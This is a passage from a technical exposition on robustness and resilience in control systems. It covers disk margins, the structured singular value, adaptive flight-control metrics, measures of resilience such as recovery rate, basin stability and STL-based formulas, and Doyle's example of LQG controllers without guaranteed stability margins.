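A real plant usually differs from its model in gain and phase at once, but each classical margin measures the tolerated change in one while the other stays fixed. Seiler and colleagues show that the loop with three state variables tolerates a 3.6-fold rise in gain alone or 29.1 degrees of lag alone, but becomes unstable when a 23 per cent rise in gain is combined with 23 degrees of lag. They also construct a loop that has a phase margin of 45 degrees and tolerates more than a doubling of gain alone, but becomes unstable under very small combined changes. Designers who worked by hand with simple controllers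 rarely produced such loops. A program that searches over many controllers can, because it may improve both classical margins while making the loop less tolerant of combined changes.

The disk margin measures tolerance to combined changes. It multiplies the loop's response by a complex number f, whose size changes the gain and whose angle shifts the phase. In the balanced version,

f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α,

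where δ is any complex number smaller than α. When δ is zero, f is 1 and the loop matches its model. With α = 2/3, the gain alone can halve or double, and the set also contains many combinations of smaller gain changes with phase shifts. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop is stable for every f in the set.

Calculating it requires the frequency response L(jω), the complex number by which the plant and controller together multiply a sine wave of frequency ω. The loop reaches the edge of instability when 1 + fL(jω) = 0 at some frequency, because a sine wave then returns from its trip round the loop exactly as it started and sustains itself. Put S = 1/(1 + L) and substitute the formula for f. The condition becomes

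(S(jω) − ½)δ = 1.

This equation has no solution if |S − ½| times |δ| is below 1 at every frequency. The model's own loop is stable, and a gradual change in δ could make it unstable only by passing through a solution. The disk margin is therefore 1 divided by the peak of |S − ½| over all frequencies. In the loop with three state variables, the peak is 2.18, so the margin is 0.46. This guarantees stability when the gain is multiplied by a factor between 0.63 and 1.59, or when the phase shifts by up to 25.8 degrees. These ranges are narrower than the classical margins because the guarantee also covers combined changes in gain and phase.

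Control engineers call the peak gain of a stable linear system over all frequencies its H-infinity norm. The reasoning above is a case of the small-gain argument. If two stable systems form a feedback loop and the product of their peak gains is below 1, the loop is stable. So the perturbation can be an unknown system with its own dynamics, as long as the designer can bound its peak gain.

The same argument gives the stability radius, the size of the smallest change to the matrix A that makes dx/dt = Ax lose its stability. If the change may contain complex numbers, the radius is 1 divided by the H-infinity norm of (sI − A)⁻¹, with s = jω. The radius can be far smaller than the decay rate suggests. For example, the system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂ has both eigenvalues at −1, so every departure eventually decays quickly. But adding εx₁ to the equation for x₂ moves the eigenvalues to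 −1 ± 10√ε, and one of them reaches zero when ε is only 0.01.

A stability margin is meaningful only in relation to the errors the designer expects. A common rule of thumb is to have 45 degrees of phase margin and enough gain margin for the gain to double or halve. Seiler and colleagues compare the measured responses of many hard disk drives with the simple model used to design their controllers. The model fits well at low frequencies, but at higher frequencies the drives differ from it and from one another. A phase margin of 45 degrees may therefore be ample for a slow controller but too small for a fast one on the same drive.

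### Several uncertainties at once

Most aircraft have several control channels, and testing each channel separately can give a false picture. Seiler and colleagues use a simplified spinning satellite with two. If g₁ and g₂ are factors that multiply the gains of the two channels, its controlled motion reduces to

dx₁/dt = −g₁x₁ − 10(g₁ − 1)x₂ and dx₂/dt = 10(g₂ − 1)x₁ − g₂x₂.

For positive gains, the satellite is stable when g₁g₂ + 100(g₁ − 1)(g₂ − 1) is positive. If one gain is 1, the second term vanishes and the other gain can take any positive value, so each channel tested alone has a perfect gain margin and 90 degrees of phase margin. But two 10 per cent errors of opposite sign make the satellite unstable, because gains of 0.9 and 1.1 give 0.99 − 1 = −0.01.

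The structured singular value, written μ (mu), extends the small-gain argument to such cases. The analyst collects the separate perturbations δ₁, δ₂ and so on along the diagonal of a matrix Δ and puts everything else into a matrix M. At each frequency,

μ(M) = 1 / (the smallest possible value of the largest |δᵢ| for which det(I − MΔ) = 0).

A large μ means that small perturbations can destabilise the loop. The multi-loop disk margin is 1 divided by the peak of μ over all frequencies. For the satellite it is 0.0997, which allows both gains to vary independently only between 0.905 and 1.105. Perturbing the two measurements as well roughly halves the permitted variation. The diagonal form of Δ represents the assumption that an error in one channel does not leak into another. The ordinary H-infinity norm also covers errors that do leak, so it could reject a safe design.

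Computing μ exactly is hard because the perturbations interact. The determinant contains products of them, as the satellite's condition does, so the analyst can't find the worst value of each one separately. The general problem is NP-hard, and the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the number of perturbations, so engineers compute bounds instead. Any destabilising combination that a search finds gives a lower bound on μ and a failure to try in a detailed simulation. Engineers get an upper bound by rescaling the signals in M, which leaves μ unchanged, until the matrix's ordinary norm is as small as possible. This bound gives a margin that they can guarantee.

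The method also handles robust performance by treating the performance requirement as another perturbation. For an aircraft's pitch controller, Seiler and colleagues found that the gain at the control input could vary between 0.44 and 2.26. When they also perturbed the vertical force and pitching moment to allow for errors in the aerodynamic model, the range for each of the three narrowed to between 0.65 and 1.54.

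### Why these margins do not carry over to an adaptive loop

All these measures rely on a frequency response, which describes a linear loop with fixed constants. In an adaptive loop the gain depends on the signals, so the loop has no single frequency response.

A change in gain also has a different effect in an adaptive system, where it acts like a change in the adaptation rate. Suppose that damage multiplies the effect of the controls by g, so that the running example becomes dx/dt = ax − gkx. If K stands for gk, then dx/dt = (a − K)x and dK/dt = gγx². These are the original equations with an adaptation rate of gγ. Without delay, x therefore converges for every positive g, and the gain margin is infinite. In *Stability and Performance Metrics for Adaptive Flight Control*, Stepanyan, Krishnakumar and colleagues show more generally that the adaptive loop has at least the reference model's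 gain margin if some setting of the controller would make the plant behave exactly like that model. They warn that this margin does not mean the same as in a linear loop, because the adaptation rate absorbs the change in gain.

The response of an adaptive loop also does not scale with its input, and its delay margin depends on its history. In a fixed linear loop, a disturbance ten times larger causes a response ten times larger and leaves the margins unchanged. In the earlier runs of the example, which started from x = 2, the gain settled at 2.73 with γ = 0.5 and at 5.58 with γ = 5. Freezing the gain at those values gives delay margins of 0.47 and 0.25 seconds. With γ = 0.5 but x starting at 20, the gain ends at 15.2 and the margin is just under 0.1 seconds.

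Classical margins can be used again if the parameters are frozen, and Stepanyan and colleagues propose measuring them when adaptation switches off or settles. These margins apply only to the frozen loop, which matters because a loop can be stable at each frozen setting and still be unstable while it moves between them, as the example of switching between two stable systems showed.

### NASA's metrics for adaptive flight control

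Stepanyan and colleagues proposed twelve measures for a NASA project on aircraft that stay controllable after damage. The measures cover margins, tracking error, control effort, unwanted coupling between pitch, roll and yaw, and structural loads. Five of them compare the adaptive aircraft with a reference model that engineers build for each type of damage, using full knowledge of that damage.

The main stability measure is the delay margin, because a delay has a clear meaning in nonlinear loops as well as linear ones. At the time, no established method could calculate it for adaptive controllers, so the team estimated it by simulation, increasing the delay in the control signal until a state exceeded a chosen threshold, such as twice its normal response. The result depends partly on that threshold.

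Their test case was a simulated transport aircraft that loses the outer 26 per cent of its left wing while flying level at 15,000 feet. The adaptive controller had to recover level flight, make a turn and then descend. The simulations ran at two adaptation rates:

| Measure | Adaptation rate 50 | Adaptation rate 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay margin | 0.199 s | 0.090 s |
| Peak tracking error | 0.376 | 0.435 |
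| Accumulated tracking error | 0.579 | 0.584 |
| Peak deviation of the control signal | 0.299 | 0.443 |
| Accumulated deviation of the control signal | 0.386 | 0.523 |

The errors and deviations are fractions of the corresponding values for the reference model. Adapting four times as fast cut the delay margin by more than half. Designers normally accept a smaller delay margin in return for closer tracking, but here the peak tracking error rose. Stepanyan and colleagues suspected that the cause was the starting values of the adaptive parameters, which were all zero, and called for more work on how to set them. When they repeated the test with 0.07 seconds of delay already in the loop, the remaining margins were 0.129 and 0.020 seconds, each exactly 0.07 seconds less than before.

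These figures show that the measure behaves consistently and detects the risk of fast adaptation. They are narrow evidence of robustness, because the uncertainty set consists of one kind of damage, one flight path and a range of delays. The metrics also have no required levels, so they are not yet criteria.

Others tried to recover the classical margins by approximation. Nguyen and Boskovic, in *Bounded Linear Stability Margin Analysis of Nonlinear Hybrid Adaptive Control*, replaced the adaptive loop with an approximately equivalent linear one and found that a high adaptation rate can reduce its phase margin. Bakhtiari-Nejad, Nguyen and Krishnakumar, in *Adjustment of Adaptive Gain with Bounded Linear Stability Analysis*, used this kind of analysis to adjust the adaptation rate during flight and keep the estimated margin at a required level. Stepanyan and colleagues thought that such approximations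 still needed a firmer theoretical basis. *A process to obtain robustness metrics for adaptive flight controllers* describes a statistical method that runs many randomised simulations to find where the adaptive controller fails, fits a linear controller with similar limits, and takes that controller's gain and phase margins as worst-case equivalents.

### Delay margins with a proof

A margin found by simulation covers only the cases simulated. Matsutani, Lavretsky and colleagues looked for adaptive controllers with a guaranteed delay margin, at first for a small class of plants. *Computable Delay Margins for Adaptive Systems With State Variables Accessible* (Hussain, Yildiz and colleagues, 2017) extended this work to plants with one input and any number of measured states, and gave a formula that a designer can evaluate before the system runs.

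The controller follows a reference model and uses projection, a rule that keeps the adaptive parameters within preset limits. The parameters therefore stay bounded whatever the delay, so only the tracking error remains to be bounded in the proof. If the error becomes large, it drives the critical parameter to its limit within a finite time. Near that limit, the controller behaves almost like one with a strong fixed gain, and the designer has chosen the limit so that this loop is stable for short delays. The error then shrinks again. This argument applies from any starting state, but it proves only that the error stays bounded, not that it goes to zero.

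For a second-order plant that may be stable or unstable, with a natural frequency of up to 0.133 radians per second, the formula gives a delay margin of 4.78 milliseconds. In simulation, the errors grew without limit only when the delay exceeded 245 milliseconds, about fifty times as long. The guarantee therefore does not cover a control computer that updates 100 times a second, because the 10 milliseconds between updates exceed the margin, even though the loop would probably work.

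The formula takes the smaller of two terms. The first falls as the adaptation rate or the size of the command rises, and in the example it is the smaller term for commands above about 31. The second falls as the limits on the parameters widen. Wider limits let the controller handle a greater variety of plants, so enlarging the uncertainty set in one direction shrinks it in another.

Delay is one kind of unmodelled dynamics. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved a similar result for a plant with one state whose control signal passes through an unknown stable system, such as a slow actuator. The systems covered include the actuator-like dynamics of the Rohrs counterexample, a well-known case in which adaptation becomes unstable. The main condition is that the loop is stable for every plant in the set when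 the adaptive gain is at its upper limit.

Applying that condition to the running example shows how much the form of the unmodelled dynamics matters. Suppose that a is 1 and that the actuator is a critically damped second-order system with a natural frequency of 20 radians per second. It delays slow signals by 0.1 seconds, the same as the pure delay considered earlier. The loop is stable for fixed gains up to 36.1 with this actuator, but only up to 15.1 with the pure delay. The two behave alike at low frequencies, but at high frequencies the actuator weakens the signal while the delay passes it on at full strength. An engineer who had measured only the lag of slow signals could not tell which limit applied.

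## Resilience: whether function survives or returns after disruption

A robustness claim covers only the conditions in its uncertainty set. The fixed loop that tolerates an extra delay of 0.148 seconds may face one of 0.3 seconds, and an aircraft designed for gusts may lose part of a wing. Resilience concerns whether the system keeps working in such cases, how much performance it loses, and how soon it recovers, if at all. Researchers roughly agree on this much but not on a definition, and Proverbio and colleagues report that the literature contains as many as 70.

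### The main meanings

Much of the current usage comes from ecology. In *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, Holling (1973) distinguished two properties that ecologists had tended to treat as one. Holling used "stability" for a system's ability to return to an equilibrium after a temporary disturbance, with faster return and less fluctuation meaning greater stability. "Resilience" was the ability to absorb change and persist while keeping the same relationships between populations.

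In Holling's terms, the fir, spruce and birch forest of eastern Canada has low stability and high resilience. The spruce budworm, an insect that attacks fir trees, had six outbreaks there between the early 1700s and Holling's time, and was very rare between them. Between outbreaks, fir crowds out spruce and birch. When the fir is mature and several dry years follow one another, the budworm multiplies, kills much of the fir, and then collapses as its food runs out. Spruce and birch gain room, young fir grows back, and the cycle starts again. Populations fluctuate enormously, yet every species survives, partly because of these fluctuations.

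Holling (1996), in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, gave the two properties the names most writers now use. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance and speed of return to equilibrium, a usage for which Holling cites the ecologist Stuart Pimm, among others. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts to a different regime. Holling had called engineering resilience "stability" in 1973, but it differs from Lyapunov stability, which does not specify a speed of return.

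The useful meaning of resilience depends on how many stable states the system has. With the gain k fixed above a and no delay, the three-equation example returns to zero from every starting point. No shock can move it to another stable state, so the only thing to measure is how fast it returns. A system with several stable states may return quickly after small shocks but fail to return after a large one.

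Holling also argued that improving one kind of resilience can damage the other. In the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed intensely for a time and then moved on. The grazing favoured deep-rooted grasses that survive drought, while the pauses favoured more productive grasses that do not. Ranchers then kept a steady, moderate number of cattle on the land. Output became steadier and at first higher, but the productive grasses took over. A drought that the grassland would once have survived could then turn it into scrub.

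Resilience has another meaning in resilience engineering, a field that grew out of the study of accidents. David Woods, one of its founders, uses the word to mean above all the capacity to adapt when events go beyond what anyone planned for, as when a hospital turns its corridors into wards after a disaster. Quick recovery from routine disturbances is weak evidence of this capacity. *Resilience* (2026) combines this capacity to adapt with robustness. It defines resilience as the capacity to maintain functionality in the face of change and argues that a system with little robustness must compensate by adapting. It also warns that too much uncoordinated adaptation can erode a system's existing robustness.

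Control engineers concerned with attacks use a more operational definition. In 2009, Craig Rieger and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory defined a resilient control system as one that tracks its own state and maintains an accepted level of operation under disturbances, including unexpected and malicious ones. Tracking the state matters because an attacker may falsify measurements so that, for example, the operators of a power grid believe it is running normally when it is not.

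*Dynamic Games for Secure and Resilient Control System Design* (2019) argues that control systems need resilience as well as robustness and security because no real system is perfectly robust or secure, so some disruptions will get through. In *Disentangling Resilience from Robustness*, Zhu and Başar (2024) describe a three-stage model for dealing with these disruptions, with stages roughly before, during and after a disruption. They emphasize preparing in advance and responding automatically.

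An accident on the International Space Station illustrates the stages of preparation, response and recovery. Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, recount that a software failure fired the thrusters of the newly docked Nauka module, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. The preparation was having other thrusters that could push back. The response was to fire them, but this happened only after a delay. The station recovered fully only after Nauka ran out of fuel. A designer could improve any of the three stages separately, for example by automating the response without adding thrusters. Zhu and Başar think that a comprehensive theory of resilience and metrics for it are still missing.

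### Recovery rate and size of shock in one model

The self-activating gene of Proverbio and colleagues, an earlier example of robustness, is also simple enough to compare several measures exactly. Let x be the concentration of the gene's protein:

dx/dt = −x + 2x²/(1 + x²) + 0.1.

The protein decays at a rate equal to its concentration. The middle term is the production that the protein itself stimulates, which levels off at 2, and 0.1 is a constant background production. Setting the right side to zero and multiplying by −(1 + x²) gives

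(x − 0.5)(x² − 1.6x + 0.2) = 0,

so the equilibria are at about 0.137, 0.5 and 1.463. From any concentration below 0.5 the system goes to 0.137, and from any concentration above it the system goes to 1.463. The gene is in effect either off or on, and 0.5 is the threshold between the two basins of attraction.

Engineering resilience asks for the recovery rate r, at which a small departure decays. At a stable equilibrium x*, it is minus the slope of the right side:

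r = 1 − 4x*/(1 + x*²)².

This gives 0.47 for the lower state and 0.41 for the upper one. Ecological resilience is the distance to the basin boundary, which is 0.36 for the lower state and 0.96 for the upper. The lower state recovers faster but tolerates a much smaller push, so two accepted measures rank the states in opposite order.

The recovery rate also holds only for small departures. A push of 0.01 towards the threshold shrinks to a tenth of its size in 4.9 time units at the lower state and 5.7 at the upper, as the rates suggest. A push of 0.3 reverses the order, taking 10.2 units to shrink to a tenth at the lower state and 6.4 at the upper, although the system itself has not changed. The larger push moves the system from the lower state to 0.437, where decay barely exceeds production, so the return starts very slowly.

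*Basin stability* is the probability that the system returns from a randomly chosen starting state:

S = ∫ ρ(x) dx, integrating over the basin of attraction,

where ρ is the probability density of the starting states. If the disturbance is equally likely to leave x anywhere between 0 and 2, S is 25 per cent for the lower state and 75 per cent for the upper. If it leaves x anywhere between 0 and 0.8, S is 62.5 per cent for the lower state and 37.5 for the upper. An engineer can estimate S for a system with many state variables by running simulations from random starts and counting the returns. With 1,000 runs and an S near 75 per cent, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. But a high S may hide a boundary that lies very close to the equilibrium in one direction, which the distance measure would reveal.

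A disruption may instead change the system's parameters. If the strength of self-activation falls from 2 to about 1.79, the upper state merges with the threshold and disappears. The lower state disappears only when the strength rises to about 2.60. By this measure, the lower state is again more resilient.

| Measure | Lower state | Upper state | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 0.47 | 0.41 | Lower |
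| Time for a push of 0.3 to shrink to a tenth | 10.2 | 6.4 | Upper |
| Distance to the basin boundary | 0.36 | 0.96 | Upper |
| Basin stability, starts between 0 and 2 | 25% | 75% | Upper |
| Basin stability, starts between 0 and 0.8 | 62.5% | 37.5% | Lower |
| Change in self-activation that removes the state | +0.60 | −0.21 | Lower |

These disagreements are to be expected, because the measures capture different properties. In *Resilience of dynamical systems*, Krakovská, Kuehn and Longo (2021) collected 22 indicators, ten of engineering resilience and twelve of ecological resilience. They recorded whether each concerns a sudden change of state, a disturbance that varies over time, or a change of parameters.

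Some of Krakovská and colleagues' indicators describe how a system behaves while it recovers. The system dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 100x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂, used earlier as an example of a small stability radius, has a recovery rate of 1. Yet a push of 1 in x₂ makes x₁ grow to 36.8 before it decays. Krakovská and colleagues call the largest such growth the maximal amplification. In an aircraft, it may determine whether the wings break before the system recovers, even if the eventual recovery is fast.

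*How to find simple nonlocal stability and resilience measures* (2017) combines speed with distance by defining the "basin-time" as the part of the basin from which the system returns within a time limit. If the gene must be back within 0.05 of its state after 10 time units, the largest push towards the threshold from which it can recover drops from 0.36 to about 0.32 at the lower state, and from 0.96 to 0.74 at the upper.

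### Recovery rate as a warning

Measuring the distance to a basin boundary directly is risky because it means pushing the system until it fails. The recovery rate is safer to measure, and it can show that the boundary is approaching. Suppose the strength of self-activation falls from 2 to 1.8. The upper state moves from 1.463 to exactly 1, and the threshold rises to 0.77. The tolerated push falls from 0.96 to 0.23, and the recovery rate falls from 0.41 to 0.10. Someone who tapped the system lightly at intervals during this change would see each return take longer. Proverbio and colleagues give a general rule for this kind of collapse, in which a stable state meets a threshold. Near the collapse, the recovery rate shrinks in proportion to the square root of the parameter's distance from the value at which the collapse occurs.

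The level of performance alone can give poor warning of collapse. Proverbio and colleagues reproduce data from an experiment in which researchers diluted colonies of budding yeast by increasing amounts. Cell density changed only slightly over most of the range, but the colonies collapsed when the dilution factor exceeded about 1,600.

Removing the cause of a collapse does not always reverse it. If the strength of self-activation drops below 1.79, the gene switches off. Restoring the strength to 2 leaves the gene off, because the lower state is also stable at that strength. The gene switches itself back on only when the strength exceeds 2.60. Holling described something similar in the Great Lakes, where intensive fishing caused stocks of lake sturgeon, lake herring and lake whitefish to crash. Fishing then eased, but none of the stocks showed signs of returning to its earlier level. Holling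 thought that slow growth and late maturity might explain this for the sturgeon.

### Performance lost during the disruption

An operator often cares less about the state than about the service it provides. Michel Bruneau and colleagues, who studied communities hit by earthquakes, proposed in 2003 to add up the lost performance over time. If Q(t) is performance as a fraction of its normal level,

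loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, integrating from the disruption to full recovery.

On a graph of performance over time, the total loss from a disruption is the area between the normal level and the actual curve. If performance drops at once by a fraction D and then recovers exponentially at rate r, the area is D/r, so the measure combines the depth of the drop with the speed of recovery. A shallow, long disruption can therefore score the same as a deep, short one. A factory that runs at half capacity for ten hours and one that stops completely for five both lose five hours of output. The two may well be equivalent for goods that customers can wait for, but not for flight control, where an aircraft may survive ten seconds at half its normal control authority but be lost within five seconds with none.

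In the three-equation example, if x² measures the loss of performance at each moment, the total loss is the rise in k divided by γ, as the stability proof showed. In the earlier run from x = 2 with γ = 0.5, k rose from zero to 2.73, so the loss was 5.46. If a second push takes x to 2 again, k rises only to 3.24 and the loss is 1.01. A controller with a fixed gain would lose the same amount each time. The adaptive loop loses about four fifths less the second time because it has not returned to its original condition, and k starts at 2.73 instead of zero.

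The second recovery loses less performance than the first, but the second push lowers the delay margin of the frozen loop from 0.47 to 0.41 seconds. The area measures only lost performance, so it does not capture this reduction.

### Recoverability and durability

A single area also doesn't show whether the recovery lasts. In *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) treat prompt recovery and lasting recovery as separate requirements. STL, or signal temporal logic, is a formal language for stating what a measured signal must do and when. Their example is a self-driving car that should stay in its lane. A strict safety rule would forbid every departure, but a neighbouring vehicle may force the car out briefly. A resilient car returns promptly and then stays in its lane.

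Let φ be the requirement, here that the car is in its lane. The formula for resilience is

¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ.

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". In words: φ may be false, but only until some moment within the next α seconds, and from that moment φ must hold for β seconds without a break. If the car takes t₁ seconds to return and then stays in its lane for t₂ seconds, the formula has the value

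(α − t₁, t₂ − β).

The first number, recoverability, measures how far ahead of the deadline the car returned, and the second, durability, measures how much longer than required it stayed. When both are positive, the car has met the requirement.

Suppose that a car must return within α = 5 seconds and then stay for at least β = 30 seconds. A car that returns after 3 seconds and stays for 40 scores (2, 10), and one that returns after 1 second and stays for 32 scores (4, 2). Chen and colleagues keep both pairs because merging each into a single number would require judging whether fast recovery or durability matters more. They do rank a car that meets both limits above one that misses either, so a car that returns two seconds late and scores (−2, 30) ranks below the other two.

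The resilience formula is based on the first return. A car might return to its lane after 1 second, drift out 2 seconds later, and return for good at 4 seconds. It would satisfy the usual stabilisation formula, which requires only that a lasting return begin within 5 seconds, but it scores (4, −28) under the resilience formula and fails. Test length also limits the score, because if the car is still in its lane when the record ends, t₂ runs only to that point. A 20-second test therefore cannot demonstrate 30 seconds of durability.

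This approach fits Rieger's definition well, because φ can be any accepted level of operation and need not involve an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues applied it to package-delivery drones and to groups of vehicles that move as a flock. The approach does not specify a disturbance. Its score describes one recorded run, so someone still has to choose which disruptions to record.

### Reach times after loss of control over actuators

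Bouvier and Ornik consider disruptions in which some of the actuators, the devices that act on the plant, stop obeying the controller and can produce any output within their normal range, as Nauka's thrusters did. Older theories do not cover this case. Robust control requires the unwanted inputs to be much smaller than the controls. Adaptive control has to estimate unknown quantities before they change much, which may be impossible here. Work on fault tolerance usually assumes that a failed actuator is stuck or weakened.

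The damaged system is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw,

where u is the input still under control, w is the uncontrolled input, and each component of either lies between −1 and 1. Bouvier and Ornik call the system resilient if, for every w, some u can bring it from any state to any target. They then compare two times. T_N is the shortest time in which the healthy system can reach the target. T_M is the shortest time for the damaged system when w does as much harm as possible. The measure is the worst ratio over all starting states:

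r_q = inf T_N/T_M.

A value of 1 means that the malfunction causes no delay, and a value of 0.1 means that the worst journey takes ten times as long.

The simplest case has one state and no dynamics of its own: dx/dt = 3u + w. In the healthy system, both actuators can push the same way, so x can change at up to 4 units per second. After the malfunction, the weaker actuator may push against the stronger one, which leaves 2 units per second and a ratio of 0.5. If the weaker actuator had stopped working instead, 3 units per second would remain and the ratio would be 0.75. With n equal thrusters, losing control of one gives a ratio of (n − 2)/n, which is 0.8 for ten thrusters and a third for three. For two thrusters it is zero, because the remaining thruster can only cancel the faulty one.

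The definition is strict for plants that are unstable without control. If dx/dt = x + 3u + w, the healthy system can return to zero from any start between −4 and 4, because the controls outweigh the plant's own growth in that range. After the malfunction, the range shrinks to between −2 and 2. No control can bring x back from outside it, so the damaged system does not count as resilient, even though it can still handle shocks half as large as before. For such a plant, the distance to the boundary of the recoverable range is more informative than the yes-or-no test.

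The ratio is hard to calculate in general. *Quantitative Resilience of Generalized Integrators* (2021) also covers hostile takeover of the actuators, in systems that, like the one-state example, do not drift when the inputs are zero. The reach times of these systems have exact formulas. For other linear systems, the shortest time has no closed formula, so Bouvier and Ornik derive bounds with Lyapunov functions. They test the bounds on a model of a fighter jet and on a temperature control system.

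They also assume that sensors report the output of every actuator in real time, including the faulty ones, so that the controller can react to w. This is reasonable for a thruster with a stuck valve, but an attacker who controls the thruster may also be able to falsify its readings.

### Practical resilience under noise

Some disruptions come as a continual stream of small random ones. Proverbio and colleagues define practical resilience for this situation. Let A be an attractor of the system without noise. The system starts in the basin of A at a distance of at most ε from it, and noise then acts on it. It is practically resilient if, from every such start,

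P( distance from A stays at or below δ for all t between 0 and τ ) ≥ p.

The horizon τ is how long the system must last, the distance δ is how far it may deviate, and p is the confidence level.

Whether a system counts as resilient can depend on the time horizon. Suppose a system has a 1 per cent chance of escaping in each hour, regardless of what happened before. It has a 79 per cent chance of lasting a day and an 18 per cent chance of lasting a week. At a confidence level of 75 per cent, it is resilient for a day but not for a week.

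Proverbio and colleagues estimated these probabilities by simulating a model in which plankton and the herbivores that graze on them form a regular pattern in space. With weak noise, the probability that the state stayed within 0.01 of the pattern for 250 seconds was 0.12. It was 0.855 for a distance of 0.05 and 0.945 for 0.1. At a confidence level of 0.9, the pattern is therefore resilient if deviations of up to 0.1 are allowed, but not if the limit is 0.05. The probability of staying within 0.1 fell to 0.47 when the noise was nine times as intense, and to zero when it was 25 times as intense.

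For the gene's upper state, the natural choice of δ is 0.96, the distance to the threshold, because staying within that distance of the state means staying in its basin. When Proverbio and colleagues weakened self-activation towards the value at which the upper state disappears, the probability of staying in the basin dropped sharply.

Distance is not the only thing that matters under noise, since the system also pulls back with different strengths at different points. Adding up that pull between each state and the threshold gives the height of the barrier that noise has to overcome:

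barrier = ∫ |dx/dt| dx, integrating from the state to the threshold.

The barrier to escape is 0.008 for the gene's lower state and 0.062 for the upper. When the noise is weak, the average escape time grows roughly exponentially with barrier height. The upper state is only 2.7 times as far from the threshold as the lower, but its barrier is more than seven times as high, so noise would switch the gene on far more readily than off.

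Practical resilience as defined above does not allow the state to move beyond δ, even briefly, so it describes survival more than recovery. Proverbio and colleagues therefore add an asymptotic version, which allows the state to move any distance from A as long as it eventually settles within δ of A with probability at least p. They also define an attraction time, after which the state stays near A with a stated probability. In the weak-noise plankton simulations, the worst attraction time was 200 seconds for a distance of 0.01 and 67 seconds for 0.1.

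### What a measure has to fix first

These numbers can be interpreted only after specifying what is supposed to be resilient. In the three-equation example, x recovers from every push but k does not. It also matters whether resilience is judged for the whole system or for its parts. In *Resilient-Native & Intelligent NextG Systems*, an article on future wireless networks, Bennis (2025) points out that resilient parts do not guarantee a resilient network, and that a resilient network can consist of parts that are not resilient.

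The disruption must be specified just as precisely. *Quality Indicators for Collective Systems Resilience* (2014) observes that any real system is resilient to certain conditions and not to others. This is awkward for definitions based on surprise, because a disruption written into a test plan, such as pushing the gene by 0.3 or taking over a thruster, is no longer unforeseen. Each formula above therefore measures resilience to a stated class of disruptions, which is one reason to question whether resilience differs from robustness. Woods's capacity to adapt to surprise has no comparably accepted formula. The nearest substitutes measure reserves, such as the control authority that remains after a failure, or test the system with disruptions its designers did not know about in advance.

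Whether a system counts as resilient can also depend on the time allowed. A push of 0.35 at the gene's lower state counts as tolerated if the system has unlimited time, but as a failure if it has only 10 time units. Someone observing the budworm forest for a few years would see a catastrophe, although the system persists over three centuries.

The hardest choice is whether to count a changed but working system as recovered. Bennis, Samarakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems*, distinguish elasticity, a quick return to the original state, from plasticity, in which the system reorganises itself to keep functioning. The recovery rate and the distance to the basin boundary cover only elasticity, so by those measures a gene that ends up in the other stable state has failed, even if the cell still functions. The formula of Chen and colleagues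 allows plasticity, provided that φ describes the function and not how the system originally achieved it. *On Resilient Behaviors in Computational Systems and Environments* (2015) conjectures that the best resilience may be easier to reach if a system does not have to preserve its identity.

An adaptive controller's parameters will differ after almost any disturbance, so some plasticity is unavoidable. The simulated aircraft with the damaged wing could not fly exactly as before, so every possible controller would fail a criterion based on its old response. If the criterion were only a survivable landing, a controller might pass even though no pilot would accept it for the rest of the flight. Engineers who choose the criterion after seeing the results can describe almost any outcome short of a crash as a recovery, so before the test they need to specify the required function and the time allowed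 to regain it.

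## Cases in which the three criteria disagree

An engineer who tests one system for stability, robustness and resilience can get a different result for each. Some of these disagreements reflect real properties of the system, while others arise because fields define the terms differently.

### Stable but not robust

A controller can be optimal and stable, yet fail after a change of less than 0.1 per cent in one gain. The best-known example builds on the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a fixed controller that measures every state variable. The LQR minimises the total squared error plus the total squared control effort, with weights that the designer chooses.

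A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) has large stability margins. If L(jω) is the frequency response of an LQR loop with one input, then |1 + L(jω)| is at least 1 at every frequency. The edge of instability is at L = −1, so L always stays at least 1 away from it. Wherever L is real and negative, it is −2 or less, so the gain can fall by half or rise without limit. The same inequality guarantees a phase margin of 60 degrees. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) uses these guarantees in a controller that suppresses an aircraft's rolling oscillations, because they hold at every flight condition. With several inputs, the margins depend on the weights. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) points out that if the weights penalise combinations of inputs, an arbitrarily small change in one channel can destabilise some loops.

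Few plants have a sensor for every state variable. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller therefore uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements, and applies the LQR gains to the estimates. With an exact model, the loop is stable and optimal for the assumed noise, but Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that such loops have no guaranteed stability margins.

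Doyle's counterexample has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w, y = x₁ + v.

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, and v is measurement noise of intensity 1. The designer gives (x₁ + x₂)² the weight q and u² the weight 1. Both control gains then equal f = 2 + √(4 + q), and both filter gains equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Suppose that the real input is m times as strong as the model assumes. The eigenvalues of the loop are the roots of a polynomial whose constant term is

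1 + (1 − m)df.

Stability requires this term to be positive, so the loop is unstable once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). When m is 1, the loop is stable for every q and σ. But f and d are always greater than 4, so a 6.25 per cent rise in gain always destabilises it. With q and σ both at 1,000, a 0.09 per cent rise is enough. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) analyses a discrete-time version with the same weights and finds a phase margin of 0.07 degrees.

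The margins shrink as q or σ rises. Engineers had often raised these numbers because they believed this made a loop less sensitive. Doyle suggested that a less optimal filter, designed for fictitious extra noise, might restore some robustness.

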